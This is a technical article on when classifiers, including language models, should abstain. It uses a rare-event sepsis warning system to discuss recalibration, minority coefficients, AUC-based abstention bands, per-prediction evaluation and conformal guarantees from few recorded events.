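Recalibration usually does little to reduce the ranking error. Suppose three patients score 20%, 5% and 1%, and an engineer finds these scores five times too high and corrects them to 4%, 1% and 0.2%. The order is unchanged, so if there is time to review only one patient, it will be the same patient as before. A rescaling that never reverses the order of two scores cannot change which cases a selector rejects first. Recalibration does matter when the threshold is based on costs. If the hospital refers everyone above 0.5%, it would refer the third patient before the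 correction but not after.

The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by the same number. This never changes how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes, but occasionally can when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot construct two cases whose confidences go from 57.6% and 51.2% to 41.1% and 42.8% after scaling, but such reversals need an unusual pattern of logits.

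They tested this on several photo collections. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the figures for Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car. The gap is averaged over all levels of coverage, so a gap of 0.176 means that accuracy was on average 17.6 percentage points below the ideal.

| Method | Small network: calibration error | Small network: gap | ResNet-18: gap | WideResNet-50: gap |
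|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.025 | 0.159 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

Temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of the small network's calibration error but did not change the gap. The ensemble narrowed the gap for every network. With self-adaptive training, the small network's gap was 0.166. Using a larger network helped far more than any of these methods, so a team with a weak classifier should probably improve it before working on the selector.

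Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test of whether the ranking can be improved. An engineer trains a second network on the classifier's internal features to predict the classifier's errors. If the second network predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. The second network gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10, but on Stanford Cars it did better than every method except the ensemble.

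Like selective risk, the gap counts all errors equally, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge. At the hospital, a program that never raised an alarm and abstained at random would have a gap of only 0.1 percentage points.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a case when given the patient's notes and two labels to choose from. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, so the probabilities of the two labels can serve as scores. Rabanser and Papernot tried this with Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) and 0.082 for the version with 12 billion. For the smaller version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. They chose these quarters by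 how much people and language models agreed, so some of the difference may reflect questions that models get wrong. Temperature scaling again left the gap unchanged, and an ensemble narrowed it.

A language model can also abstain in words. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. More than 35,000 of the questions have no definite answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time on a sample.

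The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained varied by question set, from nearly all in one about things nobody knows to almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made little difference among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often gave definite final answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones without indicating this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct answers is the cause. Instructions describing when to abstain helped models both with and without the extra reasoning training. The models date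 from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

An operator could try to apply Chow's rule to a language model by stating the rule in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in April 2026. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. The four leading models they tested abstained more often as t rose, but when t was 75% or 90%, all four scored worse than a program that always abstains.

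In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Moon tested 12 versions of four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point with that line and lowered it slightly without it. One version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

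Moon then told each model the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so the models no longer had to estimate it themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. They were reacting to the wording of the prompt, which a high abstention rate would have hidden. A warning system's operator can avoid this problem by taking a score from the model and applying the threshold in ordinary software.

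### Training language models to abstain

Much reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Several newer methods give 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. By the same reasoning as Chow's rule, the model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% if λ is 1 and 99% if λ is 99.

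*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reported that adjusting the reward for abstention effectively controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false statements. But *KARL* (2026) found that training can collapse with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so once every response is "I don't know", they all score the same and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derived this kind of collapse mathematically.

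Another approach trains the model to report a confidence with each answer by rewarding accurate confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (July 2026) compared 13 reward schemes. Under one of them, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.005 but accuracy fell from 31% to 0.1%, since a model that is almost always wrong is well calibrated if it reports almost no confidence. The best scheme reduced calibration error to 0.06 while accuracy rose to 72%. But the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 63% to 67%, so the model had barely improved at identifying its own errors.

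In October, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared training a model with training a separate selector (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). They used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Training the model with four versions of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong, to estimate whether an answer was correct. Compared with using the model's own calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

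Their reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, which may explain why it failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) reports that a model can learn to follow a stated confidence target without a separate selector. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two thresholds, but it did not follow new ones consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. After training on four thresholds, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test that Moon had set in advance.

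Separate selectors perform poorly on new kinds of question. On a second set of questions, Terven and colleagues' selector scored worse than always abstaining. Moon's threshold, calibrated on TriviaQA, did worse at 75% on another set than the simple instruction to answer or abstain. A hospital could recalibrate a selector on its own patients, but Terven and colleagues used 500 questions to recalibrate theirs, and 500 of the hospital's patients would include, on average, only 0.5 cases of sepsis.

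## Does it abstain on the right cases when events are rare?

A classifier can achieve a very low selective risk by abstaining on most of the events. If the hospital's classifier withholds its 5,000 least confident answers, it abstains on nearly 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis. Its other 95,000 answers are all "no alarm", and only about 20 of them are wrong, a selective risk of 0.02%.

### Why events end up among the abstentions

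Because events are few, a method tuned for overall accuracy can handle them badly with little loss of accuracy. Events also tend to lie near the boundary between the two answers, since the evidence for an event has to overcome a low base rate. If one case in five is an event, the odds are 1 to 4. Evidence that quadruples the odds brings a case to 1 to 1, a score of 50%, where the classifier is least confident. Equally strong evidence against an event brings a case to 1 to 16, a score of 6%, and the classifier confidently answers "no event". At the hospital's base rate, evidence has to raise the odds about a thousandfold to bring a patient to 50%.

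The classifier's confident answers are therefore mostly "no event". The events it still answers on are often the ones that look most like non-events, and it gets these wrong.

### What 18 methods did with the rarer class

To measure how widespread this is, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 abstention methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. The methods included thresholds on the highest class probability, ensembles, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training. All the methods used the same network design on each dataset.

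No method was clearly better than the rest. An ensemble of ten networks always ranked best on errors, but at each coverage level the top 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable. On two-class tasks, the researchers compared each method's errors with those of a program that always gives the more common answer. At 70% coverage, the ensemble made about 36% as many errors as that program, as did a single network that abstained when its highest class probability was low. Deep Gamblers made 56% as many. Most methods came close to their target coverage, but in a separate test no method rejected every image of random noise.

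The methods differed much more in which cases they answered. For seven two-class datasets, whose rarer class made up between 6.7% and 23.9% of cases, Pugnana and colleagues calculated a minority coefficient. Treating the rarer class as the event,

minority coefficient = share of events among answered cases / share of events among all cases

A coefficient of 1 means the classifier abstains on events and non-events at the same rate. At 70% coverage, the average coefficient was below 0.50 for 11 of the 18 methods. SelectiveNet had the lowest, at about 0.375.

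Multiplying the coefficient by the coverage gives the share of events that receive an answer. For SelectiveNet at 70% coverage, that share is 0.375 × 0.70, or about 26%. It abstained on the other 74% or so of events, compared with 30% of all cases. Even at 99% coverage, it abstained on about 6% of events, compared with 1% of all cases.

### Who sees the abstentions

If nobody examines the abstentions and the default is "no alarm", a classifier that selects cases like SelectiveNet misses 74% of the events, plus any it misclassifies among the cases it answers. The error rate among the answered cases still improves. Pugnana and colleagues treat a coefficient of about 1 as the ideal, which is a sensible minimum when nobody examines the abstentions.

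If people examine every abstention, a low coefficient is an advantage. Reviewers would then look at 30% of the cases and see 74% of the events. With a coefficient of 1, they would see only 30% of the events, the same as if the cases were picked at random. With a coefficient of 0, they would see every event.

For a warning system with enough reviewers, this second reading is the better one, but the coefficient doesn't measure the reviewers' workload. If SelectiveNet's figures held at the hospital, reviewers would examine 30,000 patients to find 74 events, whereas the hospital's 7,075 highest-scoring patients include 90. The coefficient also doesn't show whether the classifier is right about the events it does answer, so the remaining 26% could all be misses.

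Pugnana and colleagues also warn that reviewers may come to associate abstention with one class. Loan officers, for example, might assume that an applicant is a bad risk because the classifier abstained. With a base rate of 10% and SelectiveNet's coefficient, about a quarter of the abstentions would be events. That is higher than the base rate, but a reviewer who treated every abstention as an event would still be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

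### Choosing the band by ranking

Two methods in the benchmark, PLUGINAUC and AUCROSS, kept their coefficients close to 1 at every coverage. Both come from *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022). The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores, however rare events are.

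An analyst can compute the AUC by taking, for each non-event, the share of events that score higher, and averaging these shares. Removing a non-event whose share is below the average raises the AUC, and such non-events are the ones with high scores. Removing an event with a low score raises the AUC for the same reason. Pugnana and Ruggieri look for the band of scores in which both are true, so that abstaining raises the AUC whether or not the case is an event. For a dataset with n events, the edges are

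lower edge = the score that a share AUC − 1/n of the events exceed

upper edge = the score below which a share AUC × (1 − base rate) of all cases fall

Suppose the hospital's classifier has an AUC of 0.95. The upper edge of the abstention band is then the score that 94.9% of patients fall below, which is almost exactly the old alarm threshold. The lower edge is the score that 94 of the 100 septic patients exceed. Since 80 of them score above the old threshold, the band contains about 14 septic patients, and the classifier still answers for the 80 with the highest scores. Selection by confidence would withhold answers for nearly all of those 80.

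PLUGINAUC sets these edges on held-out cases. AUCROSS divides the training data into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. It sets the edges from the pooled scores, then trains a final classifier on all the training data. The band is centred midway between the two edges in the ranking, then widened or narrowed to reach a chosen coverage.

One of the test datasets, GiveMe, shows the trade-off. The task is to predict which borrowers will be in financial distress within two years, and 6.7% of the 37,500 test cases are events. The figures below are calculated from the rates that Pugnana and Ruggieri report at a target coverage of 75%. Both columns use the same classifier with different bands.

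| | Highest class probability | PLUGINAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 28,400 | 28,100 |
| Wrong answers | 570 | 1,700 |
| Events among the answered cases | 600 | 1,900 |
| Abstentions | 9,100 | 9,400 |
| Events among the abstentions | 1,900 | 600 |
| AUC on the answered cases | 0.738 | 0.904 |

With selection by highest class probability, 98% of the classifier's answers were correct, but this is hardly better than always answering "no distress". The classifier made 570 errors on the 28,400 borrowers it answered for, and answering "no distress" for all of them would have made about 600. Setting aside the supposedly difficult borrowers also made the ranking worse. The AUC was higher, at 0.861, when the classifier still answered for 99% of borrowers.

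PLUGINAUC makes three times as many errors because it keeps three times as many events. But a classifier can keep an event without detecting it. At the usual threshold of 50%, PLUGINAUC keeps 1,900 events, yet its correct alarms outnumber its false ones by only about 200.

The last two counts of cases in the table matter most if people review the abstentions. Events make up 21% of the cases reviewers would receive under selection by highest class probability, compared with about 6% under PLUGINAUC, which is slightly below the base rate. A lender with reviewers should therefore prefer selection by highest class probability, and a lender without them should prefer PLUGINAUC.

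Another drawback of AUC-based selection is that AUCROSS has to train six classifiers instead of one. This took a few seconds on tables but about four hours on photographs of cats and dogs, compared with 44 minutes for PLUGINAUC. Pugnana and Ruggieri recommend AUCROSS for tables and PLUGINAUC for images.

Both methods also need recorded events to set the lower edge, whereas an ordinary coverage threshold needs no labels. With the hospital's 100 events, the lower edge would depend on the six lowest-scoring ones. The rarest event that Pugnana and Ruggieri tested was loan default, with a base rate of 1.8%, which is 18 times the rate of sepsis at the hospital. Their test data contained about 226 defaults. When AUCROSS reduced its coverage from 99% to 75%, the AUC rose from 0.616 to 0.635, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

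### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found the same fall in AUC in medical data. Its models estimate whether an intensive-care patient has each of 25 conditions, using health records, chest X-rays or both. The training data covered 7,841 cases, and the share of patients with a given condition ranged from 6% to 45%.

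The models abstained on the cases with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at a score of 50%. Lechuga López and colleagues computed the AUC at many levels of abstention and summarized the results as a "selective AUC", which would be higher than the AUC on all cases if abstention worked. MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra are three designs that combine records with X-rays.

| Model | AUC on all cases | Selective AUC | Calibration error (percentage points) |
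|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse after temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| MedFuse with rare labels weighted more heavily | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

Abstention lowered the average AUC of all five basic models. The results for individual conditions closely followed the base rate. With MedFuse, the selective AUC was higher than the ordinary AUC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, and lower for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The exception was conduction disorders of the heart, which the X-ray model identified unusually well. The largest fall, from 0.856 to 0.560 (little better than chance), was for acute cerebrovascular disease, a group that includes strokes and affected 8% of patients.

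Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to poor calibration for the rarer class, which the overall calibration error hides. MedFuse's average error was only 2.1 points, but when calculated separately, the error was 49.2 points for patients who had the condition and 8.9 for those who did not. In all three combined designs, conditions with a larger error among patients who had them also tended to have a lower selective AUC.

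That explanation is doubtful, because the separate figures don't measure calibration in the usual sense. Everyone in the first group has the condition, so a score of 10% counts as 90 points too low even if exactly one in ten patients with that score has it. The rarest condition, a group of upper respiratory diseases, affected 6.3% of patients. MedFuse's error for it was 92.1 points for patients with the condition, 5.5 for those without and 0.7 overall. A program that gave every patient a score of 6.3% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its errors for the two groups would be 93.7 and 6.3 points.

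The large errors may therefore arise mainly because the models could not distinguish patients who had a rare condition from those who did not. If so, better evidence, such as a more informative test, would help, but recalibration would not help much. Temperature scaling, for example, left MedFuse's selective AUC unchanged. The advice to report results for each class still holds, because the overall calibration error did not show that abstention would fail.

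### Giving rare labels more weight

The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Lechuga López and colleagues weighted errors on rare positive labels more heavily during training, and MedFuse's selective AUC rose from 0.705 to 0.764. That is higher than its AUC on all cases, so abstention now helped on average. But the gains varied widely between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. Conditions with large errors for affected patients still had the lowest selective AUCs.

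Simple arithmetic suggests why the weighting helps. If each event counts w times in training, a well-fitted classifier turns a true probability p into the score

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w at 50, a patient whose probability of sepsis is 1.96% gets a score of 50%. The classifier is then least confident about patients near 1.96% and can confidently raise an alarm for those well above it. In the earlier example, where a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the review band narrowed towards 1.96% when reviewers were scarce. Setting w to this ratio therefore centres the abstentions where the rule in that example would put them with few reviewers.

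The price is that the scores are no longer probabilities. MedFuse's calibration error more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.9 points. An engineer who knows the weight can reverse the formula with

p = s / (s + w(1 − s))

and should do so before applying any threshold based on costs. A trained network only approximates the formula, so the converted scores need checking against outcomes.

### One patient, many predictions

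Each patient has so far counted as one case, but sepsis software usually scores the same patient many times. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used electronic health record system, gives a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 1,049 of which (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. A score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

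They first counted each stay once, as most clinical studies do. For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for any other patient, the highest score of the whole stay. They then counted each prediction separately. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

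| | Counted by patient | Counted by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts that a septic patient set off more than eight hours before the sepsis began. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alerts, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. And choosing the score requires knowing when sepsis began, which no clinician knows in advance.

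Counting by prediction is closer to what a clinician faces when an alert appears, but the results depend on the chosen time windows. Earlier studies of the same model found smaller gaps. In one, covering four hospital systems, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 by patient and 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction, with a 12-hour window. In another, which tested a locally trained version, the AUC was 0.89 by patient and 0.84 by prediction. The gap in Boston may therefore be unusually large.

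Hospitals often mute alerts for a while after a clinician dismisses one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alerts caused later ones to be muted as sepsis approached. Referrals could fail the same way if a reviewer cleared a patient at noon and the system sent no further referral until 8 p.m.

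Coverage also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose a classifier scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, and abstains on 1% of the scores. If the abstentions fall at random, 62% of patients will have at least one each day. If they all concern the same few patients, the figure could be as low as 1%. Coverage is 99% of scores in both cases. To plan staffing, a hospital needs to know how many patients the classifier will refer per shift. To judge safety, it also needs to know how many septic patients had an alarm or a referral early enough for treatment to help.

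## What can be guaranteed from a handful of recorded events?

A hospital may want to guarantee that its classifier will answer "no alarm" for at most 1% of septic patients. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s, uses held-out cases to set thresholds that meet such a limit even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated. The number of events in the held-out cases limits how strong the guarantee can be.

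### The recipe

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use conformal prediction to decide when a two-class classifier should abstain. An engineer sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training and measures how strange each one is for its recorded class. A common measure is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave that class. An event scored 0.30 then has a strangeness of 0.70, and a non-event scored 0.30 has a strangeness of 0.30. To allow an error rate of α, the engineer ranks these values from lowest to highest and takes as the cut-off the one in position

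⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an α of 10%, it is the 90th value.

For a new patient, the classifier tests both labels. It keeps "event" if the patient's strangeness as an event is no higher than the cut-off, and tests "no event" the same way. If it keeps only one label, it gives that label as its answer, and if it keeps both or neither, it abstains. The probability that it rejects the true label is at most α, because the new patient is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking.

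This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that the held-out and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption, but a hundred scores from the same patient do not. A hospital that scores patients every 15 minutes should therefore count patients rather than scores when calculating n. The assumption also fails when conditions change after calibration.

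Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues reject a case as ambiguous if both labels survive and as novel if neither does. With the common measure of strangeness, though, a case loses both labels only if its score is in the middle. If the cut-off is 0.3, a patient scored 0.5 keeps neither label, while a broken sensor's readings scored 0.001 keep "no event". To reject the sensor's readings as novel, the measure has to compare them directly with known data. In one test, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues used the distance to the most similar known case of the same class.

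### Why each class needs its own guarantee

A single cut-off for all cases promises very little about events. Let K be the share of all cases that keep their true label, K₁ the share of events that do and K₀ the share of non-events. With a base rate of π,

K − K₁ = (K₀ − K) × (1 − π) / π

At the hospital, the last factor is 999. If 90.09% of non-events keep their label, the system meets a 90% guarantee even if every event loses its label.

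The remedy is to calculate one cut-off from the held-out events and another from the held-out non-events, which is called class-conditional or Mondrian conformal prediction. The first cut-off is the lower edge of the review band, and the second is the upper edge. With 100 held-out events and a 10% cap on misses, the lower edge is the tenth-lowest event score. The hospital has so many non-events that it could also cap false alarms at 0.1% of them, about 100 in 100,000 cases.

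*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) compared the two versions on four drug-research tasks, with a target of 90%. The last column is calculated from the average number of labels kept per compound.

| Task: predict whether a compound | Share in the rarer class | Rarer class keeping its label, single cut-off | Rarer class keeping its label, separate cut-offs | Minimum abstention, separate cut-offs |
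|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a certain enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 23% |
| Enters the brain from the blood | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 26% |
| Triggers a cell's stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 49% |
| Fails clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 75% |

Separate cut-offs met the guarantee for the rarer class, but on the toxicity task this meant abstaining on at least three quarters of the compounds. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found the same trade-off across 15 datasets and seven learning algorithms. On average, separate cut-offs raised the share of rarer-class cases that kept their true label from 30.5% to 92.2%, while abstentions rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. For failures of a truck's air-pressure system, which made up 1.7% of cases, that share rose from 0.8% to 89.8%.

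An event that keeps its label has not necessarily raised an alarm, since it may have kept both labels and gone to a person. The cap on misses also applies to all events, including the referred ones. If the cap is 10% and the classifier gives a definite answer on only 20% of events, half of those answers could be "no alarm". For all cases together, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate among the answers:

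error rate = (α − share with no label) / share with one label

If α is 5% and 2% of cases keep no label while 88% keep one, then 3.4% of the answers are wrong. An operator cannot make the same calculation for events alone, because nobody knows which of the unlabelled cases are events.

The guarantee also doesn't cover reviewers' errors. With the hospital's review band, 10 of 100 septic patients got "no alarm" and 30 were referred to reviewers. If the reviewers miss 20% of those 30, the hospital misses 16 of the 100.

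### How far 30 events go

Suppose the hospital has held out 30 events. The lowest useful edge for the review band is the lowest of their scores. A new event is equally likely to take any of 31 places in the ranking, so it scores below all the others with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. The recipe cannot guarantee a lower probability, because it would need a 31st score and there are only 30. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains that when a class has fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, its cut-off becomes infinite and its label is never ruled out. The classifier can then never answer "no alarm". Capping the probability of a miss at 1% takes at least 99 events.

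Even the 3.2% is only an average over all the sets of 30 events that the hospital might have collected. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object that a clinic calibrates its system once and then uses it on many patients, so an unlucky set affects all of them. They classified images of bowel tissue, aiming to include the true label among the predicted labels 90% of the time. When they calibrated on ten images, 19% of the calibration sets led to predictions that included the true label less than 85% of the time. This shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

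For the hospital's 30 events, the effect of bad luck can be calculated exactly. If a threshold truly misses a share b of events, the chance of seeing no miss among n events is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 events, b is 9.5%. The same limit applies when the hospital uses the lowest of the 30 scores as its threshold.

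| Held-out events, none missed | Cases needed at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Lowest average miss rate that can be promised | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 30,000 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 299,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

To support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the hospital therefore needs 299 events without a miss, or about 299,000 cases. If the classifier misses one event, the hospital needs 473 events. These events must be separate from the ones used for training, and extra non-events do not lower the upper limit on the miss rate.

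### Searching for a threshold

An engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best may simply pick a lucky one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this in a procedure called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. The user chooses a maximum selective risk and a small probability δ that the true risk exceeds it. On m labelled cases, the procedure tries about log₂ m thresholds, halving the remaining range each time. If the classifier answers a cases at some threshold and gets k of them wrong, the procedure finds the error rate b that solves

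Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (a choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵃ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

If the true error rate were above b, the probability of seeing so few errors would be lower than the figure on the right. If b is below the user's maximum, the procedure tries a threshold at which the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise, it tries one at which the classifier answers fewer. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 images to set the threshold, a maximum error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

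Missed events barely change selective risk, so an engineer at the hospital could instead apply the bound to events alone and count each "no alarm" as an error. With 30 events, the search would try five thresholds, each with a δ of 1% so that the overall δ is 5%. Even with no misses, the bound would then be 14.2%, compared with 9.5% for a single threshold with a δ of 5%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to avoid that loss. For each threshold, the method uses held-out data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high. If the engineer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, from safest to riskiest, and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full 5% significance level. With 30 events and a 10% cap on the miss rate, a threshold with no misses passes, because a true miss rate of 10% would produce that result only 4% of the time.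 A threshold with one miss fails. With a 5% cap, even a threshold with no misses fails, because a true miss rate of 5% would produce that result 21% of the time, so the method returns no threshold.

Learn then Test can also cap several error rates at once. In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues capped both the share of familiar images that the system wrongly rejected as novel and the share of remaining images for which its predicted labels left out the true one. A warning system could cap misses and false alarms in the same way.

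### Training under two caps

Those procedures leave the trained classifier alone and only move its thresholds. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, published in September, build the caps into training. Their method learns two regions, C₁ for cases that could be events and C₀ for cases that could be non-events, and abstains where the two overlap. It minimizes the probability of

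C₀ ∩ C₁

while at most a share α₁ of events falls outside C₁ and at most a share α₀ of non-events falls outside C₀. By their convention, a case outside both regions can go to class 0. If that class means "no event", referral would be safer, and the caps would still hold.

With limited data, the method can exceed each cap by a slack of

εⱼ = C √( [d log(e nⱼ) + log(1/δ)] / nⱼ )

where nⱼ is the number of training examples in class j, C is a constant and d measures how complicated a boundary the classifier can draw. Kalan and colleagues do not give C a value. If it were 1, with a d of 10 and a δ of 5%, the slack would be 3.6 percentage points for the hospital's 99,900 non-events and 77 points for its 100 events. The excess abstention, compared with the best possible rule, has a similar bound that uses the total number of cases. Plentiful non-events therefore tighten the bound on unnecessary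 abstentions without tightening the cap on misses.

A deterministic rule cannot avoid some slack. Kalan and colleagues construct an example in which the only way to stay strictly below both caps is to abstain on everything. They also describe a randomized rule that sometimes replaces a learned region with one containing every case. This rule meets the caps on average but abstains more often.

They then prove that no method can do much better. For any learner that nearly meets the caps, there is some population in which its excess abstention is likely to be at least a constant times √(d/n). The proof uses pairs of points that are almost equally common in the two classes. A learner that cannot determine which point belongs to which region has to include both points in both regions, and so abstains on them. This lower limit matches the upper one apart from logarithmic factors. However, the proof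 assumes that the two classes are equally common, and it does not show how much more excess abstention a rare event would cause.

In six experiments with both caps at 5%, Kalan and colleagues compared their method with Lei's 2014 method, which sets thresholds on estimated class probabilities. The table gives averages over ten runs for one version of their method, a small neural network.

| Task | Abstention, Lei | Abstention, Kalan and colleagues | Error rates in the two classes, Kalan and colleagues |
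|---|---|---|---|
| Disorders of the spine | 35.0% | 25.9% | 4.7%, 5.4% |
| Simulated telescope signals | 59.7% | 43.3% | 4.2%, 4.9% |
| Brain signals for imagined movement | 22.9% | 0.7% | 6.6%, 4.0% |
| Vowel sounds | 56.1% | 44.8% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
| Electric motor conditions | 28.3% | 1.7% | 4.4%, 5.4% |
| Artificial data | 60.4% | 40.9% | 6.1%, 5.2% |

The method abstained less on every task, but in five of the six at least one class was slightly over its cap. None of the tasks had a rare event. In the spine data, about a third of the 310 patients were in the rarer class, and each test set had only 30 of them, so one error changed the rate by 3.3 points. A hospital that trained this way could still set its final lower edge on held-out events. It would then need to fit only one number, and 30 events without a miss would support a limit of 9.5%.

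### Where more events might come from

A hospital could test its classifier on 299 simulated sepsis records. If the classifier missed none of them, its miss rate on simulated records would be below 1% at 95% confidence. Applying this bound to real patients assumes that real events are no harder to detect than simulated ones, which only real events can test. If the hospital has 30 real events and all of them resemble the simulated records, then at the same confidence level, up to 9.5% of real events could still be of a kind that the simulator never produces, and the classifier might miss all of those.

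Pooling data from several sites assumes that events look alike everywhere. If ten hospitals contribute 30 events each and the classifier misses none, the pooled miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a hospital that accounts for a tenth of the events could have a miss rate of nearly 10% while the other nine have none. The pooled bound applies only to the group as a whole, and each hospital's own 30 events show only that its miss rate is below 9.5%, at the same confidence.

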